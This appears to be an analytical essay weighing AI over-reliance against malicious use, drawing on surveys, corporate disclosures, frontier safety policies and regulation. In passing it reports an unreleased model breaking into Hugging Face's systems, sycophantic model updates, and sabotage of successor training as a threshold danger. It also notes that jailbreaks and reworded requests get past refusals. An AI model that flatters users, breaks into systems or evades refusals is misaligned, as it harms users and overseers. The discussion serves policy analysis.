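For over-reliance, 5% is startling. It is hard to imagine one wrong answer killing a million people, so the harm would probably have to accumulate or spread through some critical system. Earlier, we used an invented rate of one serious harm per million people who use ChatGPT for health information each day, which gave 40 cases a day. If all of those people died, about 73,000 would die over five years. That toll is "severe" on this scale and would have to be nearly 14 times higher to be catastrophic.

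Saeri and colleagues warn that their panelists were specialists in AI risk, not practised forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. These problems affect the absolute figures most, but could also affect the ranking, because experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

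That may be part of the reason over-reliance came eighth on one list and 20th on the other. All 272 experts could choose it as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale does not capture. None of the scale's ten areas covers lost skills or weakened judgement, which some experts mentioned in their comments on over-reliance. One described a gradual erosion of critical judgement that "evolves silently". The ranks may also make the gap look larger than it is, since only 0.05 points separated the five highest scores.

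A bigger problem is that the nurse's case fits another heading at least as well. "False or misleading information" covers AI systems that inadvertently produce false statements, and its description mentions people harmed by decisions based on them. It ranked fifth for severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe under current practices. The over-reliance heading also includes emotional dependence and criminals who exploit a user's trust. Therefore, neither rank measures over-reliance as defined here.

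Rao and colleagues' figures also depend heavily on where a classifier puts a wrong answer that somebody believed. Adding misinformation to over-reliance and loss of agency gives a combined share of 10.6% for developers, 13% for researchers and 15% for incidents in the news. Malicious use still leads in research and in the news, but by much less, and developers write more about the combined group than about malicious use. The combined group is too broad a measure of over-reliance, because it includes false answers that nobody acted on.

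### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied what the world's largest companies say in public about the same 24 risks. They selected the 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, then searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model labelled the relevant passages, and human reviewers decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company acknowledged a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

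Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The table shows the results for five risks. The last column covers only those of the 100 companies whose sectors the surveyed experts had judged extremely vulnerable to the risk in question.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Extremely vulnerable sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 56% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 49% |
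| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 31% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% | 39% |
| Over-reliance | 6% | 1.5% | 13% |

Companies that deploy AI acknowledged over-reliance less often than deliberate misuse, and the experts' ratings of their responsibility do not justify the difference. The experts rated that responsibility at 4.1 out of 5 for over-reliance, and gave the same rating for fraud and for weapons and cyberattacks. Of the 96 such companies in the largest 100, 6% acknowledged over-reliance, 28% fraud, and 34% weapons and cyberattacks.

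Companies' financial interests are a more likely explanation. Saeri and colleagues observe that companies free to choose what they report tend to include risks to their own finances and omit those that harm others. The "Weapons and cyberattacks" category includes malware written with AI, and a bank that warns its investors about such malware is describing itself as a possible victim. If the bank's chatbot gives customers bad advice, the customers may bear most of the loss. The difference between 35% and 6% may therefore reflect who would bear the loss more than any judgement about which harm is worse.

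The 6% also represents only six companies, and it would have been 9% if reviewers had read three more companies' documents differently. The documents were open to interpretation. When two people independently labelled the risks in the same passages, the average overlap in their labels was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical labels.

A company can also address a risk without naming it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. A firm that requires staff to check a chatbot's figures is acting against over-reliance even if its annual report never uses the term. A company can also name a risk and do nothing about it.

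The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots many people rely on. It also excludes model cards, the only documents that Rao and colleagues used to study developers. Because the two studies cover different kinds of writing, their low figures for over-reliance are not simply duplicates.

### People and money

None of these counts measures money or staff. The expert survey comes closest, because it asked participants to name their fields of expertise. Of the 272 experts, 111 claimed expertise in over-reliance, compared with 96 in disinformation and surveillance, 93 in fraud, and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. If these figures reflected the wider field, over-reliance would have more specialists than any of the three malicious risks.

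Counts of claimed expertise are weak evidence of how researchers divide their attention. On average, each expert claimed more than eight of the 24 fields, so many of the 111 probably spend little time on over-reliance. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk or governance, which may leave out bank fraud teams and others who fight malicious use every day, as well as human-factors researchers who study how pilots and doctors use automation.

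Adding up budgets and working hours would better show how attention is divided, but someone would first have to decide which work counts. A team that halves how often a chatbot gives wrong drug doses protects the patients of nurses who rely on it, even if the team never studies nurses. If that team's salaries count as spending on over-reliance, developers may already spend a great deal, since accurate answers also help sell the product. The total is likely to be much smaller if only research on what users do with wrong answers counts. It is similarly unclear how much security spending should count as work on AI misuse, because a system that blocks stolen accounts also stops criminals who have no interest in AI.

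## Which harms laws and developers' safety policies require to be assessed

When time runs short, developers can postpone many safety tests, but tests required by law or by their own published policies are harder to postpone. For the most capable models, these required tests mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. The risk that users will believe wrong answers is covered mostly by voluntary guidance and rules for particular products.

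### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangers a developer tests its most capable models for, and what the developer does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has two such policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the latter on 28 May, it still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

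Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies. The table shows the main dangers in each document. "Exploratory" means the developer has not settled how to assess the danger.

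| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Exploratory | No | Yes |
| AI that evades control or commits sabotage | Under research | Partly exploratory | Yes | Exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
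| A well-meaning user misled by an error | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic deals with some of the missing dangers elsewhere. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate compliance framework that includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Some of these categories come close to covering over-reliance. OpenAI's governance framework covers chemical and biological accidents as well as attacks, so it could apply to an honest chemist who releases a toxic gas by following a model's wrong instructions. But OpenAI ranks models in this area by how much useful help they give. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, for instance by giving accurate, detailed information. A model that often gets chemistry wrong would rank as less dangerous because it would be less useful to an attacker, although it would be worse for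 the honest chemist. A test of dangerous capabilities therefore cannot also serve as a test of reliability.

Manipulation is also a poor fit, because OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and a chatbot's misplaced decimal point in a dose is an accidental error. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. A company that let a model train its successors or assess their safety unsupervised might well be over-relying on it by delegating a task it should not. But the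 threshold concerns sabotage, so a model that gave nurses a wrong drug dose by mistake would not meet it, no matter how many nurses trusted the model.

The nurse's case also falls below the required scale of harm. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

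If wrong health advice from ChatGPT killed 40 people a day, as in the earlier hypothetical, each death would be a separate incident, far below OpenAI's threshold. A faulty update that gave the same wrong dose in hundreds of hospitals might count as one incident, but the threshold's wording leaves this unclear.

Ordinary fraud falls outside these policies for the same reason. None of them has a threshold for scam letters, so they separate catastrophic harm from everyday harm at least as much as they separate malice from mistakes. Developers deal with fraud mainly through their usage policies, which forbid it and let them close accounts. They also use these policies against over-reliance. Anthropic's, for example, requires businesses that offer the public AI advice in fields such as health care and law to have a qualified professional review it. This requirement is harder to enforce than a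 ban on fraud, because Anthropic can look for accounts that produce scam letters in bulk but cannot easily see whether a professional read the advice.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI has been revising its safety rules since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In August, the company announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as still in progress.

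OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

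After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the illicit copying of a model, and for misbehavior by the model itself. These searches would miss the nurse's wrong dose. Training the model to behave as its developers intend could help the nurse if it made the model more honest about uncertainty. Most of the new effort, though, goes into preventing AI systems from acting against instructions, a different problem from misuse and over-reliance.

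### Whether a tracked danger stops a release

Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further measures reduce that risk enough. Anthropic once made a stricter promise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

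The current version contains no such unconditional promise. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The company commits to delay in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

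When a frontier safety policy covers a danger, the developer has to assess it and someone senior has to answer for the result, though a bad result does not necessarily stop a release. These policies don't require either step for over-reliance, but developers do run some relevant tests.

### Tests reported in system cards

A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Many cards report on problems outside the frontier safety policies. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, covers hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Later that year, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests for its future models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports tests for sycophancy and for whether the model encourages users' delusions.

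These tests mostly grade the model's replies. In the nurse's case, a hallucination test helps estimate how often the answer is wrong, but not how often the nurse acts on it. A test for emotional reliance concerns users' attachment to a chatbot, not whether they act on its mistakes. A sycophancy test comes closer to over-reliance, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake removes a chance to correct it.

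A bad test result can block a release at OpenAI, at least in principle. The company adopted this rule after releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. It withdrew the update within days. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good, people in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy.

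In its review of the episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. This commitment covers part of what goes wrong in the nurse's case, but OpenAI has not published a threshold for it, so outsiders can't tell what rate of wrong doses would block a launch. Anthropic's scaling policy also sets no limit for hallucination or sycophancy.

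### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and makers of "high-risk" systems, which are products for particular sensitive uses. The duties for advanced models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* presents the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way for these developers to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. All signatories to the chapter must assess four "systemic" risks:

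- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that they have to follow a structured process and consider the nature and sources of each risk. The Code directs them to consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents and damage to public mental health, and it lists hallucination and unreliable performance as possible sources of risk.

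A developer could therefore conclude that millions of people acting on wrong health advice is a systemic risk, and would then have to assess it. But the developer decides whether the risk meets the Act's definition, which requires a significant effect on the EU market that can spread at scale. The governance framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the Code, and it contains only the four risks OpenAI had to include. OpenAI may have considered and rejected other risks, but the summary does not mention over-reliance as one of them.

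The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems address misuse and over-reliance directly. Article 9 requires providers to assess a system's risks from both its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output ("automation bias" in the Act), and to disregard or reverse that output.

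The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This changes the procedure rather than relying on one busy officer to stay alert. For most other high-risk systems, a provider could arguably satisfy the rule on automation bias with training and a warning, because the Act sets no limit on how often users may accept wrong output.

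These rules would cover many AI medical devices and software that a hospital uses to decide which emergency patients to treat first. They would usually not cover a general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use, even if nurses regularly ask it for doses. The general-purpose rules apply to the model behind that chatbot, but they require an assessment of over-reliance only if the developer judges that risk to be systemic. Neither set of rules may therefore require an assessment of the nurses' over-reliance.

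The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of its high-risk duties. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's clearest rule on over-reliance will therefore start more than two years after the duties on weapons and cyberattacks.

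### Two American guides

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written separate guidance on deliberate misuse and unintended over-reliance. Its generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024), names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. It also covers under-reliance, in the form of unjustified aversion to AI. Another risk, "confabulation", is confident but false output that may mislead users.

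NIST's AI 800-1 covers only misuse. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST advises developers of powerful models to work out how malicious actors might use a model, measure that risk, and manage it before release. Appendices deal with chemical and biological misuse and with cyberattacks.

Neither guide is binding. NIST wrote the misuse guide mainly for the developers who decide when to release a model, and the generative AI profile for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. The profile suggests more than 200 actions. A hospital could adopt those on over-reliance without waiting for OpenAI, which helps because the hospital controls staffing and training. But because the profile is for so many organisations, each may expect another to do the testing.

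### The International AI Safety Report and the UK institute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence for governments but imposes no duties. It divides risks into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, such as unreliable output and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

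This arrangement splits the nurse's case in two. The chatbot's wrong dose counts as a malfunction, but the report discusses automation bias under human autonomy, along with the possible weakening of critical thinking. The split is reasonable in a review of research, because different specialists study models and people. It is less convenient for someone planning tests, since the harm occurs only when the chatbot gives a wrong answer and the user trusts it. Planning is also harder because the report uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, whereas the EU Code uses it for large-scale dangers from advanced models, including biological weapons.

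The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute had already been testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

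The institute also continued to study ordinary users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a survey in which a third of UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes during the previous year. Its researchers also ran a trial in which most people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later reported following the advice. The trial shows how readily people act on a chatbot's advice, but not how often they act on wrong advice.

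In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans for work on practices inside leading AI companies, because risks now emerge earlier, while models are still under development. The institute wants to contribute to voluntary standards, not to impose requirements. Its studies of ordinary users may influence developers, but no developer has to repeat them before releasing a model.

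### Why the required tests leave out most over-reliance

The documents with the most influence over the release of advanced models mainly list attackers and uncontrolled AI as dangers. Voluntary guidance and rules for high-risk products explicitly mention over-reliance. Developers explain their focus partly by the severity of the risks. Anthropic wants its safety policy to stay focused on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

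OpenAI applies a stricter filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts under the Preparedness Framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The nurse's wrong dose is plausible and, with some effort, measurable. But it is far too small to count as severe on OpenAI's scale, and it is not novel, because hospitals made dosing errors long before chatbots. A scam letter is also neither severe nor novel by these criteria. The filter makes sense for deciding which dangers justify stopping a model, but it is a poor way to rank total harm because it leaves out small harms that happen very often.

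Another reason is that developers can do more about some risks than others. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states that the company addresses each risk according to its impact and how much the company can affect it today. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but it cannot decide whether a hospital ward has a pharmacist at night. This is a good argument for sharing responsibility with hospitals but a weaker one against testing, since a developer can measure how often people notice its model's errors and change how the model expresses doubt.

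OpenAI also argues that some risks are hard to test before release. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company moved persuasion out of that framework and into its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It later gave a similar reason for its approach to manipulation, saying that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The argument partly applies to over-reliance, which also depends heavily on real users. But over-reliance is harder to detect than an influence campaign, which investigators can recognise by its coordinated accounts, because a nurse who believes a wrong dose looks like any other satisfied user.

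The laws have done little to widen the range of harms that developers' policies cover, partly because lawmakers drew on those policies. GovAI describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. California's law, as Anthropic explains, requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic (2026) has proposed that governments also require tests for such risks. OpenAI then wrote its governance framework to meet the new legal requirements. A harm that the early policies left out could easily be left out of the laws and later policies too. The EU's high-risk rules are an exception because they grew out of product safety law, which already required manufacturers to allow for careless customers.

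## Is over-reliance neglected? The argument and its objections

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance must become central to how people study and deploy language models. To show that it is also neglected compared with malicious use, someone would have to defend four premises:

1. Over-reliance does a lot of harm in total.
2. It gets less effort than its share of the harm.
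3. More effort would reduce the harm.
4. Nobody else is already doing the work.

### Small errors and rare catastrophes

One objection is that most wrong answers do little damage. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe ruins a cake, and people can often correct more serious mistakes before they cause lasting harm. Malicious use could be far worse, because one attack might kill a great many people.

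Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is a leading defender of giving such attacks priority. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he starts from the idea that mass killing requires both motive and ability. People with the skill to release a plague usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the few who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline. A model that could guide an ordinary person through weeks or months of laboratory work would remove that obstacle, and the casualties could run into the millions. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

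Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few attackers may want to use a model this way. They might be too impatient, or afraid of infecting themselves. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks relying on attackers' lack of interest would be reckless, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

One way to compare a rare disaster with a steady loss is to multiply the probability of each by the number of deaths it would cause. The figures in this table are invented.

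| Source of harm | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Nearly certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack, if ten times less likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Attack, if ten times more likely | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Over-reliance and the attack rank equally under the initial estimates. Raising or lowering the attack's probability tenfold puts one of them clearly ahead, so the ranking depends on the number that people know least about. Experience would correct a bad estimate very slowly. A decade without an attack would be about 90% likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 100 and 99.9% likely if it were 1 in 10,000, so it would do little to show which figure was right.

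In real estimates, the number of people an attack would kill is also uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

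*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase amounts to 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, a tenth of the GovAI figure. The chance of an epidemic rises by a similar amount in both estimates, so the tenfold gap comes from how many people each epidemic kills.

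Forecasts of AI catastrophes in general differ even more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by mid-century, while Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone. These estimates are for different events, and the survey would count a loss of $100 billion with no deaths as a catastrophe. But if both 2030 figures referred to an event that killed a million people within five years, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year at 0.3% and 42,000 at 21%.

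The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that probabilities of AI risk have no proper basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any ranking by expected deaths, but it doesn't remove the need to decide how to divide the budget.

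The 1,000 deaths from over-reliance are just as hypothetical, since nobody has counted the people who die because someone believed a wrong AI answer. But researchers could start counting them by auditing a sample of hospitals, and each year would add evidence. The count would be useful even to someone who expects misuse to turn out worse.

The objection also assumes that errors from over-reliance stay small and separate. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations in health care, infrastructure and public safety may buy the same AI system, so one flaw could cause failures in all of them. They also describe how several trading systems that misread the same news could cause a sudden market crash. Nobody has shown that such failures could kill as many people as a pandemic. The premise that over-reliance does a lot of harm in total is therefore plausible but unproven, and even if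 it is true, misuse could do more harm.

### Share of effort and share of harm

One objection to the claim that over-reliance gets less effort than its share of the harm comes from Rao and colleagues. They found that malicious use makes up a larger share of recorded incidents than of researchers' lists of risks. The reply is that news reports probably miss more wrong answers than frauds, though nobody knows how many more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the news covers a biased selection of incidents. But they see a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, which suggests that at least one kind of research on misuse is neglected too.

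Even accurate shares would not settle where the next pound should go. Suppose over-reliance and misuse each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and funders spend £10 million on over-reliance and £90 million on misuse. Over-reliance looks neglected, but if another £1 million would prevent five deaths from over-reliance or 20 from misuse, the money should go to misuse. Low spending often suggests that cheap improvements are still available, but someone would still have to identify them.

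A recorded toll can also be low because prevention worked. If safeguards have stopped several biological attacks, the incident databases will contain no such attacks, and spending on those safeguards will look excessive. The same is true of hospital checks that catch wrong doses before they reach patients.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Some of the harm from over-reliance may disappear without any special effort. Developers already want to reduce errors because accurate models sell better, and fewer errors mean fewer wrong answers for users to act on. On this view, research on how users respond to errors is a temporary fix.

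The reply is that people may use better models more and check them less. In the earlier example, a better model cut the share of questions on which users accepted a wrong answer from 10% to 1.8%, even though they checked less. If they then asked about five and a half times as many questions, they would accept as many wrong answers in total as before. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people check better models less. Even if they don't, growth in use could undo much of the improvement, especially if people move on to more dangerous tasks.

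Work aimed at users would also have to succeed. Ibrahim and colleagues trace over-reliance to causes in the model, the system around it and the user. A model can write in a confident tone and add citations that make it sound expert. An interface can leave out signs of uncertainty and make it too easy to accept an answer. Users have limited time and attention, so they may not check answers properly on a demanding task. Developers can change the tone and the interface without waiting for a model that makes no mistakes. The evidence that such changes help is modest. Traffic-light warnings improved doctors' scores in one trial, but explanations did little to help people catch errors in another experiment.

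There is a similar dispute over how much developers can do about misuse. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing attack, the criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud because it lacks the information that would reveal the crime. They regard training models to refuse as inherently brittle, and would rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen people's attempts to obtain materials.

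Amodei agrees that refusals are not enough, since "all models can be jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring their safety training. Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. In some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He also supports mandatory screening by companies that make genetic material to order, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. But he regards screening as an addition to safeguards on models, and expects defences against an outbreak to be too slow.

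Each side may be right about a different kind of crime. A classifier has a reasonable chance of recognising instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because few people need them, but a scam letter looks much like ordinary business writing. More spending by developers may therefore help a lot against biological weapons but rather little against fraud.

### Who already works on over-reliance

Researchers, professional bodies and regulators already work on over-reliance, so the claim that nobody else is doing so is false. Ibrahim and colleagues trace research on it through human–computer interaction, cognitive science, psychology, computer science and management. ECRI has warned about chatbots, and the EU has rules on automation bias.

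Product teams know about the problem too. In their study of large companies, Saeri and colleagues quote a Microsoft notice about its 365 Copilot assistant. The notice warns that over-reliance can lead to financial loss and to psychological and physical harm, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. The software company SAP has a policy that its AI systems must not encourage users' affection and must make clear that any social interaction is simulated.

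Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to reduce much of the remaining risk, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. Their main example is self-driving cars. They think safety partly explains why Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also say market pressure may have failed in social media, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. The nurse's wrong dose is more like a social media harm than a car crash, because customers cannot punish a developer for an error that nobody traces to its model.

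It is also unclear how much the existing work affects the release of new models. The Microsoft notice warns customers about a risk, but it does not set a rate of errors accepted by users that would delay the product. The paper by Ibrahim and colleagues has co-authors at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, so people at a leading developer and a government testing body know about the problem. Yet the main frontier safety policies contain no threshold for it.

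It is therefore easier to defend the narrower premise that the people who decide whether to release a general-purpose model rarely have to consider how often users will catch its errors. This supports adding over-reliance to the tests that inform those decisions, but not taking money away from work on misuse.

The objection that others are already doing the work also applies to misuse. Banks, police forces and email providers were fighting fraud long before chatbots appeared, so a developer's work on fraud has to improve on what they already do. Pandemic prevention is different. Narayanan and Kapoor note a long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on it.

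### Reasons to put misuse first

Attackers adapt to defences. A fraudster whose account has been closed opens another and rewords the request, whereas nurses do not try to get round hospital software that rejects unsafe doses in order to harm patients. According to Amodei, Anthropic has to keep upgrading its classifiers. Effort on misuse is therefore needed just to maintain existing protection.

This is a good reason to keep funding defences against misuse, but it does not show that developers should always provide them. If attackers can easily get round a model's refusals, spending more on email filters might do more good. Over-reliance can also change in response to what developers do, even without an opponent. Training on users' approval, for example, may reward convincing wrong answers and so make the remaining errors harder to notice.

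Attackers can also start quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can skip the slow changes an organisation makes before it can use AI well. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies with weak defences to be at real risk from AI cyberattacks. However, they oppose broad restrictions on what developers can release, because these burden the companies that make the tools and their legitimate users, while malicious actors may get similar models elsewhere within months. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

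Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since become more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their September response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they describe cyberattacks as an urgent risk and admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at them. They still favour defences against specific dangers, including biological ones. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience "the most neglected component today" of society's defences.

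In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also written in September, Amodei (2026) named loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as serious risks, but not over-reliance by users. His legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, include mandatory risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. The assessments could cover over-reliance if lawmakers asked for it.

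Another argument for putting misuse first is that people who die in a biological attack never consented to the risk, whereas a chatbot's user chose to ask it a question. This argument carries some weight when an adult takes a chatbot's advice about a holiday or an investment. It fails in the nurse's case, because the patient did not choose the chatbot and may not know the nurse used it. The same is true of a client whose lawyer relies on a chatbot. Even the user has not really accepted a risk that the answer's confident tone hides. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to protect third parties from both misuse and over-reliance.

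### Reasons to put over-reliance first

Over-reliance can cause harm without an attacker. A biological attack requires someone who wants to kill, gets useful help from a model, obtains the materials and carries out the plan. Each step can fail, and Amodei considers the lack of willing attackers the best objection to his argument. For the nurse to give a wrong dose, a chatbot has to make a mistake during ordinary work and the nurse has to believe it. This makes over-reliance more frequent but not necessarily worse, because one successful attack could do more harm than many years of wrong doses.

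Over-reliance can also weaken the human checks that protect people from other dangers, including misuse. Suppose a software company has an automatic filter that catches 95 of every 100 malicious changes to its code, and a human reviewer who catches four of the remaining five, so one gets through. If the reviewer starts to assume that the filter has caught everything and finds only one of the five, four get through, and the attackers' success rate quadruples even though their attacks have not improved.

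Narayanan and Kapoor's own case depends on such checks. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that human control will remain central to the use of AI, and that financial controls and safety rules give several layers of protection against systems that act against their makers' wishes. Those layers protect less if the people in them approve whatever an AI recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor expected businesses to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI would be too unreliable to make commercial sense. By September 2026, they had admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. That admission concerned companies' control of their own agents, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that hospitals and banks will supervise AI well without being required to.

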